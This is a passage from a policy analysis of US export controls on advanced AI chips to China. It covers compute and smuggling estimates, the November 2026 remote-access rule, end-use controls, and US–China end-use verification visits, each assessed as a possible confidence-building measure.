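About a third of the chips therefore depend on foreign memory, much of which the controls now forbid. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. David Feith, who supports the controls, cites an Institute for Progress estimate of 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents for Huawei in 2026. One Nvidia B300 equals roughly 2.5 H100s, so that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of Epoch AI's estimate.

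Smuggling makes up part of the shortfall. For Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), analysts estimated that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. They approached the number from two directions:

- **Diversion.** They added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations, for chips that never arrived and for smuggling that nobody had detected.
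- **Resale.** They multiplied the number of vendors on China's grey market by the volume each one probably sells, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports.

The diversion estimate is weakly supported. Two alleged schemes account for nearly nine-tenths of the total before adjustment for undetected diversion, and courts have not ruled on most of the allegations. The analysts assumed that authorities and reporters detect about a quarter of diversion, a rate based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents would imply a total of about 350,000 if the detection rate were 80%, and 2.8 million if it were 10%.

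Still, other evidence also points to chip smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, using press reports and a search of Chinese online marketplaces that found 132 listings. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. Investigators can document far less; the nonprofit C4ADS (2026) traced 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million in total.

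Chinese companies have also rented chips in foreign data centres, a practice BIS began to restrict in November 2026. ServerNews, in *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relays a South China Morning Post report that puts this rented compute at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If this second-hand figure is right, it equals about half the compute that Epoch AI's smuggling estimate implies China held at home at the end of 2025.

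China trails the United States by much less in AI models than in compute. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, even though the United States owned far more and better chips. In late November 2026, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, put the American lead at nine months, up from three to six months, though this is his judgement rather than a measurement.

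Even nine months is a surprisingly short lag. A sevenfold gap in compute is a little under three doublings. If model quality depended only on compute, and the compute needs of large models double every six to ten months, as Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate, China would be roughly 17 to 28 months behind. Better algorithms, rented chips and training on the outputs of American models explain some of the difference. The United States also spreads its compute across several rival developers and a great many users. The controls appear to have greatly reduced China's computing power but delayed its models relatively little.

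It is harder to tell how much of the compute gap is due to the controls, for the same reason as with CoCom. Nvidia led Huawei before 2022, and China has itself restricted imports of some chips that Washington was willing to sell. The memory bottleneck is the strongest evidence that the controls have an effect, because without them Huawei would buy more memory from South Korea.

### Whether denial can steady the rivalry

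Supporters can point to three ways a control could make the rivalry safer even if it fails most or all of the four tests.

**Denial might give the leading developer time for safety work.** A developer with a nine-month lead can spend three months testing a model and still release it first, but with a three-month lead, the same testing would use up its whole advantage. On this view, chip controls protect everyone, including China, from a leading developer that rushes its releases.

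The time gained through export controls helps only if someone uses it for safety, and the United States has not promised to. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the purpose of the policy as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own. Triolo also reports an argument among American officials that the first country to reach superintelligence will gain a decisive strategic advantage. A Chinese planner who takes that seriously would see each extra month of American lead as dangerous. The case for controls as a confidence-building measure would be stronger if Washington published what it meant to do with the lead and let others check, but then the reassurance would come from that commitment rather than from the controls.

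**Denial might discourage a race that the target cannot win.** A government that sees no prospect of catching up has less reason to cut corners trying. The gap certainly looks forbidding. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* goes as far as to say that a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would not bring it to half of Nvidia's. (This is hard to square with Epoch AI's figures, on which a thirteenfold increase would reach half of Nvidia's 2026 output.)

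So far China has responded by racing harder. Lind and Mastanduno describe a Huawei research centre for chipmaking equipment with 30,000 employees, and the latest round of the state's chip fund is worth $50 billion. Controls also protect Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. In September 2026 Huawei dropped its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeded what it could make (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

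Beijing might well have done much of this anyway. The Strategist's *US alters tech policy, puts chips on the table* (2025) predicted that looser controls would not divert China from pursuing self-sufficiency and might even speed up the effort. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. The objection holds in a narrower form. Denial can keep China behind for years, but being behind has not led China to give up on self-sufficiency, and a state that expects to stay behind for good may take risks it would otherwise avoid.

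A state that withholds chips from a rival might be able to offer them later in return for an agreement, which it could not do if it already sold them freely. State Department officials sometimes wanted to ease CoCom-era controls so that the Soviet Union would accept arms control measures.

Washington tested its leverage in spring 2025 by restricting sales to China of chip-design software and Nvidia's H20 chip. By August it had relented on both, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the lifting of chip restrictions "all part of a mosaic". The controls gained Washington relief from pressure that Beijing had applied in response to American measures, but neither government accepted any limit on its AI programme. The Strategist warned that giving ground would encourage Beijing to ask for more.

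The asset also loses value as China's own chips improve. Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the 910C, has a TPP of about 12,000, five times the H20's 2,368, although the H20 was still attractive for its memory. After Washington agreed to license the H20 again, China restricted imports of it. China's motives were surely mixed, but it would probably have accepted the chip if it had badly needed it.

The H200 is a more valuable offer at present. CFR estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. On TPP alone, though, the H200 is only about a third better than the 910C, and its value as an offer depends on Nvidia's lead in production volume as much as in chip quality. A negotiator who wants to exchange chips for an agreement on AI has a few years at most to do so.

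Trading controls away also conflicts with the other two arguments, which need the United States to keep the chips from China. Lind and Mastanduno add that trading away a military control undermines its purpose, and that American politicians gain more from tightening controls than from easing them. Beijing therefore has reason to doubt that any concession would survive the next crisis or election. To trade denial for confidence, Washington would have to give up part of its lead, limit its freedom to cut off the chips again, and get in return a Chinese promise that it could verify.

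## Controls on who uses a chip and for what

If the United States ever lifts the controls that deny China chips in exchange for a Chinese promise, the promise will be about how the chips are used, most obviously that they will not be used for the military. US export law already has rules that depend on who the buyer is and how the buyer intends to use the product. These rules are much more like confidence-building measures than a ban is, but they require officials who can distinguish between buyers and between uses.

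### Item, destination, user and use

Officials can base a licence requirement on the technical characteristics of the goods (an item-based control) or the country they are going to (a destination-based control). They can also base it on who will receive or use the goods (an end-user control) or what that person will use them for (an end-use control).

| Control | Deciding fact | Example |
|---|---|---|
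| Item-based | Technical characteristics | A TPP of 4,800 or more puts a data-centre chip in the top category |
| Destination-based | Country | Advanced chips going to Malaysia, since November 2026 |
| End-user | Recipient or user | Sales to Huawei, which BIS has listed by name |
| End-use | Purpose | Anything for a missile programme |

Changing one fact about a sale while keeping the rest the same shows what a control depends on. If a buyer switches from weather modelling to missile simulation and now needs a licence, the control depends on end use. If the licence requirement changes only when a different company places the order, it is an end-user control.

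End-use controls can cover goods that are not on any control list. An American exporter can ship an ordinary laptop to most buyers without a licence, but must apply for one if they know the laptop will go to a missile programme. The United States adopted broad rules of this kind, known as catch-all controls, in the early 1990s, after Iraq had built its weapons programmes partly with ordinary industrial goods.

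### The instruments

The Entity List is BIS's register of foreign companies, institutes and people that exporters need a special licence to supply. A committee of officials from several departments adds a party by majority vote if it has reasonable cause to believe that the party acts against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. Removing a party takes a unanimous vote. A listed company can apply for removal, so in principle it can get off the list by changing its conduct.

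BIS also lists companies for their role in an industry. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* records 140 additions, mostly chip factories, toolmakers and investors, in December 2024, when BIS was tightening its rules to impair China's production of advanced chips. A toolmaker cannot get off the list by turning away military customers if BIS objects to the tools themselves. A listing normally covers only the company it names. BIS briefly extended listings to firms at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended that rule for a year, as JD Supra's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* describes.

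Separate American rules cover the military. They define a military end use as putting an item into weapons or other military goods, or using it to develop, produce, maintain or operate them. A military end user is a country's armed forces, its national police or intelligence services, or any organisation that works to support military end uses. The last category is broad enough to include a company that has never sold a weapon.

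An end-user certificate is a signed statement in which the buyer, and sometimes the buyer's government, names the final user and the purpose and promises not to resell the goods without permission. For many licensed exports to China worth more than $50,000, American regulations have long required such a statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. This gives the ministry a part in the procedure, which is rare among American controls. Someone still has to check after delivery that the promise is being kept, for instance by visiting the buyer.

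Sellers do much of the checking before delivery. Most end-user and end-use rules apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden user or use. American regulations define knowledge to include awareness that either is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids the facts. BIS publishes red flags, such as a small bakery that orders sophisticated computers. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* counts eight new ones in the December 2024 rules. A seller who notices a red flag must look into it and, if doubt remains, hold back the goods or consult BIS. If there are no red flags that the seller notices, the seller can usually take the customer's word.

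Chip factories have a stricter duty. In 2024 a chip that TSMC had made for a Chinese design firm turned up inside a Huawei processor, although Huawei was on the Entity List. A few months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on the problem. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires factories and packaging firms to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless BIS has approved its designer or they can show otherwise. The November 2026 rule left them fewer ways to show otherwise, and Morrison Foerster notes that the remaining ones depend on where the designer or its parent company is headquartered. BIS also expects Chinese buyers of the H200 to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

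### Why a narrower control might reassure

If a Chinese online retailer and a Chinese missile institute had both applied to buy H200s under the October 2022 rule, BIS would have presumed denial for both, and an official in Beijing could fairly have concluded that Washington objected to China having such chips at all. A working end-use control would let only the retailer buy them. The official would then learn that Washington objects to the chips being used for missile work, and that someone in China can do something about that objection.

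Such a control also leaves the target with something to lose. A retailer with a regular supply of chips has a reason to keep them away from the institute that a retailer with no supply lacks. The open civilian trade could also make a narrow control a signal of good intentions.

Most of these instruments, though, do only a little better than denial on the four tests. They give the target more information about the issuer's intentions, and the Chinese end-user statement is a small step towards accepted procedures. But none of them lets Chinese officials confirm anything about the United States, and none commits the issuer to anything, since BIS can still refuse a buyer who has kept every promise.

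### Can anyone tell military computing from civilian computing?

These controls assume that officials can tell civilian use from military use. This is fairly easy for goods such as torpedo casings, which have few civilian buyers. It is harder for AI chips, which do much the same matrix multiplications whether a model plans delivery routes or artillery fire.

A cluster (a group of chips that work on a job together) can also change jobs within minutes. It might train a translation model during the day and analyse satellite images for an army at night, so an inspector who visited at noon would see only the translation work.

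Training makes the problem worse because the use that worries Washington usually comes later and somewhere else. When a company trains a general language model, the chip's end use is civilian, but the company can then copy the finished weights to any computer, including one in a military headquarters. End-use controls on the chips do not cover that transfer. Morrison Foerster notes that the November 2026 rule also removed the export classification for model weights that the diffusion rule had introduced.

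Some uses are easier to recognise. Simulations of nuclear explosions traditionally use 64-bit arithmetic, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer. A shopping site with hundreds of millions of customers clearly needs computing power to serve them. A large general-purpose model is harder to classify as military or civilian.

China's policy of military-civil fusion adds a political obstacle to the technical one. President Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015 and two years later took the chair of a new commission to oversee it. Under the policy, the armed forces and private firms share researchers, suppliers and data. It also makes companies' promises of civilian use less credible. A Chinese company may sincerely intend to serve only civilians, but American officials doubt that it could refuse if the state asked for its model, and a 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support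 state intelligence work.

Paul Triolo replies that all militaries draw on civilian industry, which is a fair point. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle cloud contracts worth up to $9 billion, so a Chinese official who applied the American reasoning to American data centres would have to call them military too. This shows that the standard is one-sided, but military and civilian computing are still just as hard to separate. Triolo's point suggests that the difficulty comes from the technology and would remain even if Beijing dropped the policy.

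Military-civil fusion also undermines the message a narrow control is supposed to send. A retailer can stop selling chips to a missile institute, but if the objection is to the strategy of the retailer's government, the retailer cannot resolve it.

American rules have moved away from how buyers use a product and toward facts that officials can establish more easily. Until 2020, the military rule for China covered only military end uses. BIS then added military end users, because the mixing of civilian and military industry in China made end use so hard to establish. In 2023, a test of where a buyer's parent company is based followed for advanced chips.

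### The remote-access rule of November 2026

By 2026, renting Chinese companies access to Nvidia chips abroad had become a large business. Megaspeed, for example, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology giants, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole*. The Bureau of Industry and Security states in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that its new rule aims to stop companies from getting round the limits on shipments in this way.

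The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes its main provision as an end-use control. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere abroad, that will give a "significant volume of computing power" to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. BIS reviews applications case by case. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator has to apply. Data centres that were already serving them have 90 days from November 19, 2026, until February 17, 2027.

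A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. With the H200's TPP of 15,832:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator can therefore rent out up to 757 H200s, or about 95 servers of eight chips each, without a licence. Newer chips reach the threshold in smaller numbers, about 300 in the case of Nvidia's B300.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million chip-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024. Its H800 chips had the same 16-bit speed as the H200, so 757 H200s would need about five months for the same run. The rule therefore allows a serious project by the standards of late 2024, but very little by those of 2026, when Huawei's site at Horinger has more than a hundred times as much compute as 757 H200s.

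Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres count together if a network lets them share resources and balance work as one system. Building the chips into foreign equipment does not help either, because the usual allowance for small shares of American content does not apply.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks which products or videos to show a customer. BIS's stated reason is that they "do not pose the same national security threat". But whether a recommender is harmless is partly a political judgement. When the American government defended its law on the sale of TikTok before the Supreme Court in January 2025, it argued, among other things, that China could use the app's recommendations to manipulate Americans.

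A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if BIS receives the monthly reports described in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with consequences such as import restrictions and a lower standing in the American control system.

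### A use control that depends on a headquarters

Changing the facts of a case one at a time makes the remote-access provision look less like an end-use control. In each row below, the customer rents more than 12 million TPP.

| Customer | Work | Data centre | Licence under the provision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese retailer | Recommending products | Malaysia | No |
| Chinese retailer | Training a chatbot | Malaysia | Yes |
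| Chinese hospital group | Reading scans | Malaysia | Yes |
| French retailer | Training a chatbot | Malaysia | No |
| Chinese retailer | Training a chatbot | Virginia | No |

The rule would treat the same work differently for a French retailer than for a Chinese one, but switching the work from a chatbot to medical scans would make no difference. In substance, this is an end-user control with a size limit and one exemption for use, which covers recommenders. BIS can call it an end-use control because it defines the forbidden use as serving Chinese customers.

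Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* traces the headquarters test to an end-user control of November 2023 and notes that the diffusion rule moved the test to another section of the regulations. In its May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described the licence requirements in that section as "destination-based". That label is arguably the most accurate, since the test extends a control on China to Chinese companies wherever they are located.

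BIS could argue that the size limit serves as an end-use test. Small customers use a few hundred chips for many purposes, while a customer that needs thousands is probably training or running advanced models, which the rule targets. This is a reasonable argument for separating advanced AI from ordinary computing, but the limit does not separate military from civilian use. It may even catch civilian uses and miss military ones, since an army can run a finished model on a few dozen chips, while a popular chatbot needs many thousands. BIS justifies the rule by citing models "capable of supporting" military and intelligence work. Like the case for denial, this is a claim about what the customer could do.

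The provision also leaves out data centres in the United States, because it covers only foreign ones. *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports an estimate that about 13% of China's remote access to American AI chips is to chips in the United States. Most of that is probably ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, renting the equivalent of about 60,000 of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips by the end of 2026, though the estimate runs from 10,000 to 200,000. If those chips are about as powerful as the B300, 60,000 of them come to roughly 200 times the threshold. Some may serve TikTok's American business, in which ByteDance still holds 19.9%, rather than a Chinese AI laboratory.

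The gap has a legal explanation, since chips that stay in Virginia have not left the country and the 2009 position on rented computing still covers them. It could also make sense as security policy, because American agencies can monitor a data centre at home more easily than one in Johor. The Carnegie Endowment suggests this may be why Chinese companies rent mostly in third countries. If Washington minds Chinese use less when it can monitor it, an official in Beijing might find that mildly encouraging, but might also notice that the arrangement lets American intelligence observe Chinese work without letting China observe anything in return.

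### A Chinese hospital group renting chips in Malaysia

Suppose a hospital group in Chengdu rents 200 H200s from a Malaysian operator to train a model that finds tumours in scans. The chips total about 3.2 million TPP, roughly a quarter of the threshold, so the group seems to be safe.

The operator may need a licence if a Chinese games company rents 600 chips in the same building as the hospital's. Together, the two customers use about 12.7 million TPP. Morrison Foerster describes the threshold as covering compute for "companies" headquartered in China, which suggests that all such customers count together, while Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to compute for "an entity". If all such customers do count together, the operator needs a licence because of the games company, and the hospital's work could stop while officials consider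 the application.

The group faces tighter controls if it buys chips than if it rents them. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) notes that the headquarters test also covers subsidiaries abroad. A clinic that the group owned in Kuala Lumpur would therefore need a licence to buy even one H200, though it may not need one to rent 200.

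An end-use control should let a customer like this hospital through, and case-by-case review allows officials to do so. But the exemption covers software that recommends shoes, not software that detects cancer, so the hospital has to rely on a favourable decision. The one sensible question for officials would be whether the hospital belongs to the armed forces, as some of China's best-known hospitals do. A list of military hospitals would answer that question more precisely than a headquarters test.

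### A university with a military laboratory

Harbin Institute of Technology, a large engineering university with close ties to China's defence industry, went on the Entity List in 2020. Its students soon lost access to MATLAB, a widely used American mathematics program. The listing applied to students of bridge design as well as to missile researchers.

A finer control would permit some uses of a cluster and forbid others. Suppose a military laboratory does 5% of the computing on a university's shared cluster of 1,000 H200s. BIS could license the civilian work, equivalent to 950 chips, and forbid the rest. The university's job records would show how much computing each department did, and the university could close the laboratory's accounts.

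Controls on who uses a chip are hard to enforce when researchers hold joint posts. A professor who works in both the laboratory and the computer science department can submit the same job from either account, and a model that a civilian student trains can be moved to the laboratory on a memory stick. The records are reliable only if the university keeps them honestly. Officials who cannot inspect the records will probably refuse the whole institution, which is understandable from a narrow security point of view.

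The remote-access rule could miss military work at this university and still cover civilian work. If the military laboratory rented 100 H200s in Malaysia from an operator with no other large Chinese customers, the operator would be far below the threshold. Only the older prohibitions on helping weapons programmes and military intelligence would then apply, and only if somebody knew what the laboratory was doing. A civilian department that rented 800 chips to study protein folding would bring the operator under the rule.

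### A cloud firm whose tenants change weekly

Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour. Suppose one in Singapore has the following Chinese customers over a month, counted together.

| Week | H200s rented to Chinese customers | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 7.9 million | No |
| 2 | 750 | 11.9 million | No |
| 3 | 760 | 12.03 million | Yes |
| 4 | 300 | 4.7 million | No |

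Ten extra chips in the third week would bring the firm under the rule, and its customers would leave before officials had considered an application. The firm would more likely cap its Chinese business at 757 H200s or give it up than apply. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing they provide to such customers from the rest.

The firm also has to find out who its customers are, because the rule requires "robust due diligence", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control from China. If a tenant is a three-month-old Singapore company that resells its hours, the firm would have to trace the owners of each buyer. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS told "bona fide" operators that they could keep using chips they already had, but it did not define the term (Holland & Knight, 2026). An operator that has made an honest mistake about a tenant therefore cannot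 be sure that it qualifies.

The limits on what a cloud operator can observe largely explain why BIS wrote the rule as it did. An operator ordinarily sees a customer's name, payments, number of chips and hours of use, but not what a model is for, and many customers would leave if it looked. Unlike a customer's purpose, its headquarters and the number of chips it uses are facts that an operator can look up and an enforcement officer can prove in court.

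Still, renting suits a true end-use control better than selling does. A seller cannot see how a chip is used after the sale, while the operator of a rented chip keeps the machine and the usage records, and can end the service the same day if a tenant breaks the terms. A Chinese hospital could agree to open its records to an auditor in return for an assured supply of computing time. Both governments would need to trust the auditor and its method of confirming that the hospital was really using that time to read scans.

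## End-use visits that both governments agreed to

American officials already visit Chinese companies to check what happened to the American goods they bought, and the Chinese government has to agree to each visit. The US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce agreed on the procedure in 2004. These visits come closer to being a confidence-building measure than any other part of US export controls on China.

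### What the officers look for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls such a visit an end-use check, which the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* describes as an on-site verification of whether a foreign party is a reliable recipient of American goods. Officers can make a pre-license check to find out whether the buyer is genuine before the goods leave the United States, or a post-shipment verification after delivery. The BIS *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 lists 1,786 post-shipment verifications worldwide and only 54 pre-license checks.

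After delivery, the officer's main job is to inspect the goods, or the records that show where they went. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the guidelines require officers to find out whether the goods are at the site, whether the company can account for the whole shipment and whether it uses them as the licence states. Officers also note evasive answers and signs of impropriety. They cannot conduct an investigation abroad, so they depend on what the company is willing to show them.

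An officer could count a rack of H200s in an afternoon but would learn little about their use, because a cluster can change jobs within minutes.

The auditors found that even simpler checks often went poorly. About three-quarters of the officials who made checks between 2000 and 2002 said they lacked training in key technologies such as electronics. Only five of the 25 companies the auditors visited had a copy of their licence conditions, so the other 20 could have broken a condition without knowing it existed.

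### Consent and the 2004 understanding

American officers have no authority in China, so every visit needs Beijing's permission. Checks there began after President Clinton's summit in China in June 1998. When officers had completed a hundred checks, the Commerce Department called this a good sign of cooperation. The cooperation did not last, and in January 2004 GAO's auditors singled out China among the countries that restricted access.

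Three months later the two sides exchanged letters on the End-Use Visit Understanding. The Commerce Department's *U.S., China Reach Agreement on Export Controls, Trade Promotion* (2004) explains that the understanding set procedures for the visits and gave the two governments a way to consult when problems arose. Washington's side of the bargain was vaguer, as the department hoped the understanding would allow more high-technology exports to China but did not promise any.

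The understanding seems to have helped at first. A senior Commerce official told reporters that visits had become more routine by October 2004 (USINFO, *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says*, 2004). In April 2006 the two governments set up a working group that would meet twice a year to help carry out the understanding in full. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) said the group would strengthen trade cooperation and increase "mutual trust", which is close to the language of confidence-building.

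The fullest public account of the terms comes from critics. In December 2023 the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a report on BIS that called for a new agreement. Kelley Drye's *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for "Win-At-All-Costs" Approach* lists the report's complaints:

- China has to approve each check.
- Officers have to make the check within 180 days, whereas in other countries they have up to five years after shipment.

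The second condition matters a great deal for chips because they remain useful for years. A company could keep its H200s where the licence says for six months and then move them, and no officer could follow up under the agreement.

The House report also criticized the agreement for allowing only one full-time American officer in China, according to Baker McKenzie's *House Committee Chairman Issues Report on Problems and Recommendations for BIS*. A month later BIS listed two officers in Beijing and another in Hong Kong, so either the limit had loosened or the report was out of date. Even two officers are very few for the volume of trade.

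Since December 2024, Chinese law has put the same condition on companies. The State Council's *Regulation of the People's Republic of China on Export Controls* (2024) forbids them to accept a foreign government's inspection without the ministry's consent. A company that lets inspectors in without consent risks a fine of up to 3 million yuan (about $440,000) and, in the worst cases, an order to suspend operations. The regulation also lets the ministry fine Chinese importers that break the promises they made to obtain an official end-user document for a foreign supplier, which could help Washington.

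### The 60-day deadlines

Kevin J. Kurland, the senior career official in BIS's enforcement arm, told a Senate subcommittee that China had allowed no end-use checks for at least two years before October 2022 (*Statement of Kevin J. Kurland*, 2024).

BIS put companies it could not check on its Unverified List. The Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List* (2022) gives several reasons why a check can fail. Officers may find nobody at the address, the company may be unable to produce the goods, or the host government may never schedule the visit. Suppliers can still sell to a listed company, but they cannot use licence exceptions, and they need a signed statement from the company before shipping goods that require no licence. The listing inconveniences the company, but before October 2022 it had very little effect on the government that had blocked the visit.

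On October 7, 2022, the day it issued the first chip rule, BIS announced a two-step policy. If a government doesn't let a check take place within 60 days of the request, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a check, BIS can start moving the company to the far more restrictive Entity List. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began that day, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. BIS also added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List that day and removed nine.

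The first deadline therefore fell on December 6, 2022. Ten days later BIS took 26 Chinese parties off the list after successful checks. It credited those checks to cooperation with the Chinese government. The same day, it moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because the Russian government had kept blocking visits.

One of the 26 was Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, China's best-known maker of lithography machines. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) verified the company and added it to the Entity List at the same time, for reasons that its *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022) describes as unrelated to the check. Passing the inspection established that the company was a genuine buyer but did not protect it from a policy aimed at its industry.

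More removals followed in 2023. On August 21, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023) that 27 Chinese parties had passed their checks. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Removes 4 Chinese Companies From Unverified List* (2023) reports four more removals in mid-December, and Thompson Hine's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese Entities to Unverified List* (2023) reports that BIS added 13 others within days. From October 2022 to December 2023, BIS removed 66 Chinese parties, roughly as many as the 64 it had added during 2022, though not all were the same parties.

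The August removals came a week before Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo travelled to Beijing. On August 28 she and her Chinese counterpart, Wang Wentao, announced an export control enforcement information exchange, with its first meeting planned for the following day. The Commerce Department presented the exchange as a way to reduce misunderstanding of American national security policy. Raimondo stressed that she was not negotiating that policy, so Chinese officials could use the meetings to ask what a rule meant but not to bargain over it.

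### Whether the visits continue

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) gives the best figures. It counts the post-shipment verifications that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong together in each fiscal year, which ends on September 30.

| Fiscal year | Verifications approved | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Share verified |
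|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 | 1,565,597 | 0.0054% |
| 2021 | 84 | 2,067,020 | 0.0041% |
| 2022 | 62 | 2,023,405 | 0.0031% |
| 2023 | 238 | 1,907,162 | 0.0125% |
| 2024 | 174 | 1,786,369 | 0.0097% |

The auditors' count of checks almost quadrupled in fiscal year 2023, and the new policy took effect a week into that year. The 2021 and 2022 figures seem to contradict Kurland's statement that China had allowed no checks. Hong Kong probably explains most of the difference, since BIS has a separate officer there. The auditors also counted checks that BIS approved but never made. Kurland said BIS completed over 130 checks in China in the first year of the policy.

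In 2024 officers were due to verify about one export in 10,000. This ratio understates the coverage, because most American exports to China are ordinary goods that need no licence and BIS picks the riskier shipments to check. Still, 174 visits a year would provide little coverage if China bought AI chips in large numbers.

The auditors also found 99 verifications still open in BIS's records. Officers had never carried out 23 of them, and BIS had left the other 76 unprocessed past its own deadlines, half of those for over a year. Thirteen Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results were missing from an internal watch list. The auditors blamed weak supervision at BIS rather than Chinese obstruction. BIS disputed that its enforcement in China was inadequate overall but agreed to fix the process.

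In September 2024 a senior American official was still praising Chinese help with the visits, according to The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024). The evidence since then is thinner. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, but its summary gives no separate number for China. In September 2025 it added 32 parties to the Entity List, 23 of them in China, and Export Compliance Daily lists evasion of end-use checks among the reasons. This suggests that BIS was still requesting visits and punishing evasion, but it doesn't show how often Beijing agreed. Better figures may come from the yearly reports on the checks that Congress now requires, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*.

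### Cooperation or coercion

The visits can be seen as cooperation because they began in 1998, long before the 60-day deadlines, and both governments agreed to the procedure in 2004. BIS was able to conduct its visits, and the Chinese companies regained normal trade. Wang (2023), in the China Daily article *27 Chinese entities off US list; biz to grow*, reported that the Foreign Ministry welcomed the August removals as proof that the two sides could settle specific concerns through communication and mutual respect.

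The pandemic, rather than ill will on Beijing's part, could explain the long interruption. China closed itself off in 2020, and the official The Star quoted said the improvement began when the lockdowns ended.

The timing suggests that the new deadline prompted the visits, not the easing of China's Covid rules. BIS had cleared 26 Chinese parties by mid-December 2022, when China had only just begun to drop those rules, so most of the visits must have taken place while the restrictions were still in force. They also fell within ten weeks of the new deadline. Kurland testified that the policy "led directly" to better cooperation, although BIS has an obvious interest in crediting its own policy.

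The same threat failed with Russia. Sweeping American sanctions after the invasion of Ukraine had already cut Russian companies off from most American technology, so they had little left to lose from being listed. The threat seems to have worked in China because the controls still allowed a large trade that Chinese companies did not want to lose, which is a practical argument against banning everything.

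Chinese commentators noticed the pressure. On the day the Chinese government welcomed the removals, Bai Ming, a researcher at an institute linked to the Commerce Ministry, told China Daily that the listings were part of a systematic effort to preserve American technological hegemony.

Both readings are probably right, but about different years. The 2004 understanding was a lopsided bargain, while visits resumed in 2022 more because of a threat. A threat can still produce a useful routine, since officials on both sides have to arrange each visit and discuss what went wrong, and a company that passes gains a visible benefit. But China's agreement under a deadline is weak evidence that it trusts the United States, and Chinese officials who gave way in 2022 may mainly remember being pressured.

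### The four tests

The arrangement has parts that do quite differently on the tests for a confidence-building measure.

| | Accepted procedures | Information about the issuer | Confirmation open to both | Obligation on the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-use visits (2004) | Yes | Little | No, only American officers inspect | Slight, to consult |
| 60-day deadlines (2022) | No | Yes, BIS published them | Partly, the lists are public | Slight, to remove companies that pass |
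| Information exchange (2023) | Yes | Yes, about enforcement | No | Slight, to keep meeting |

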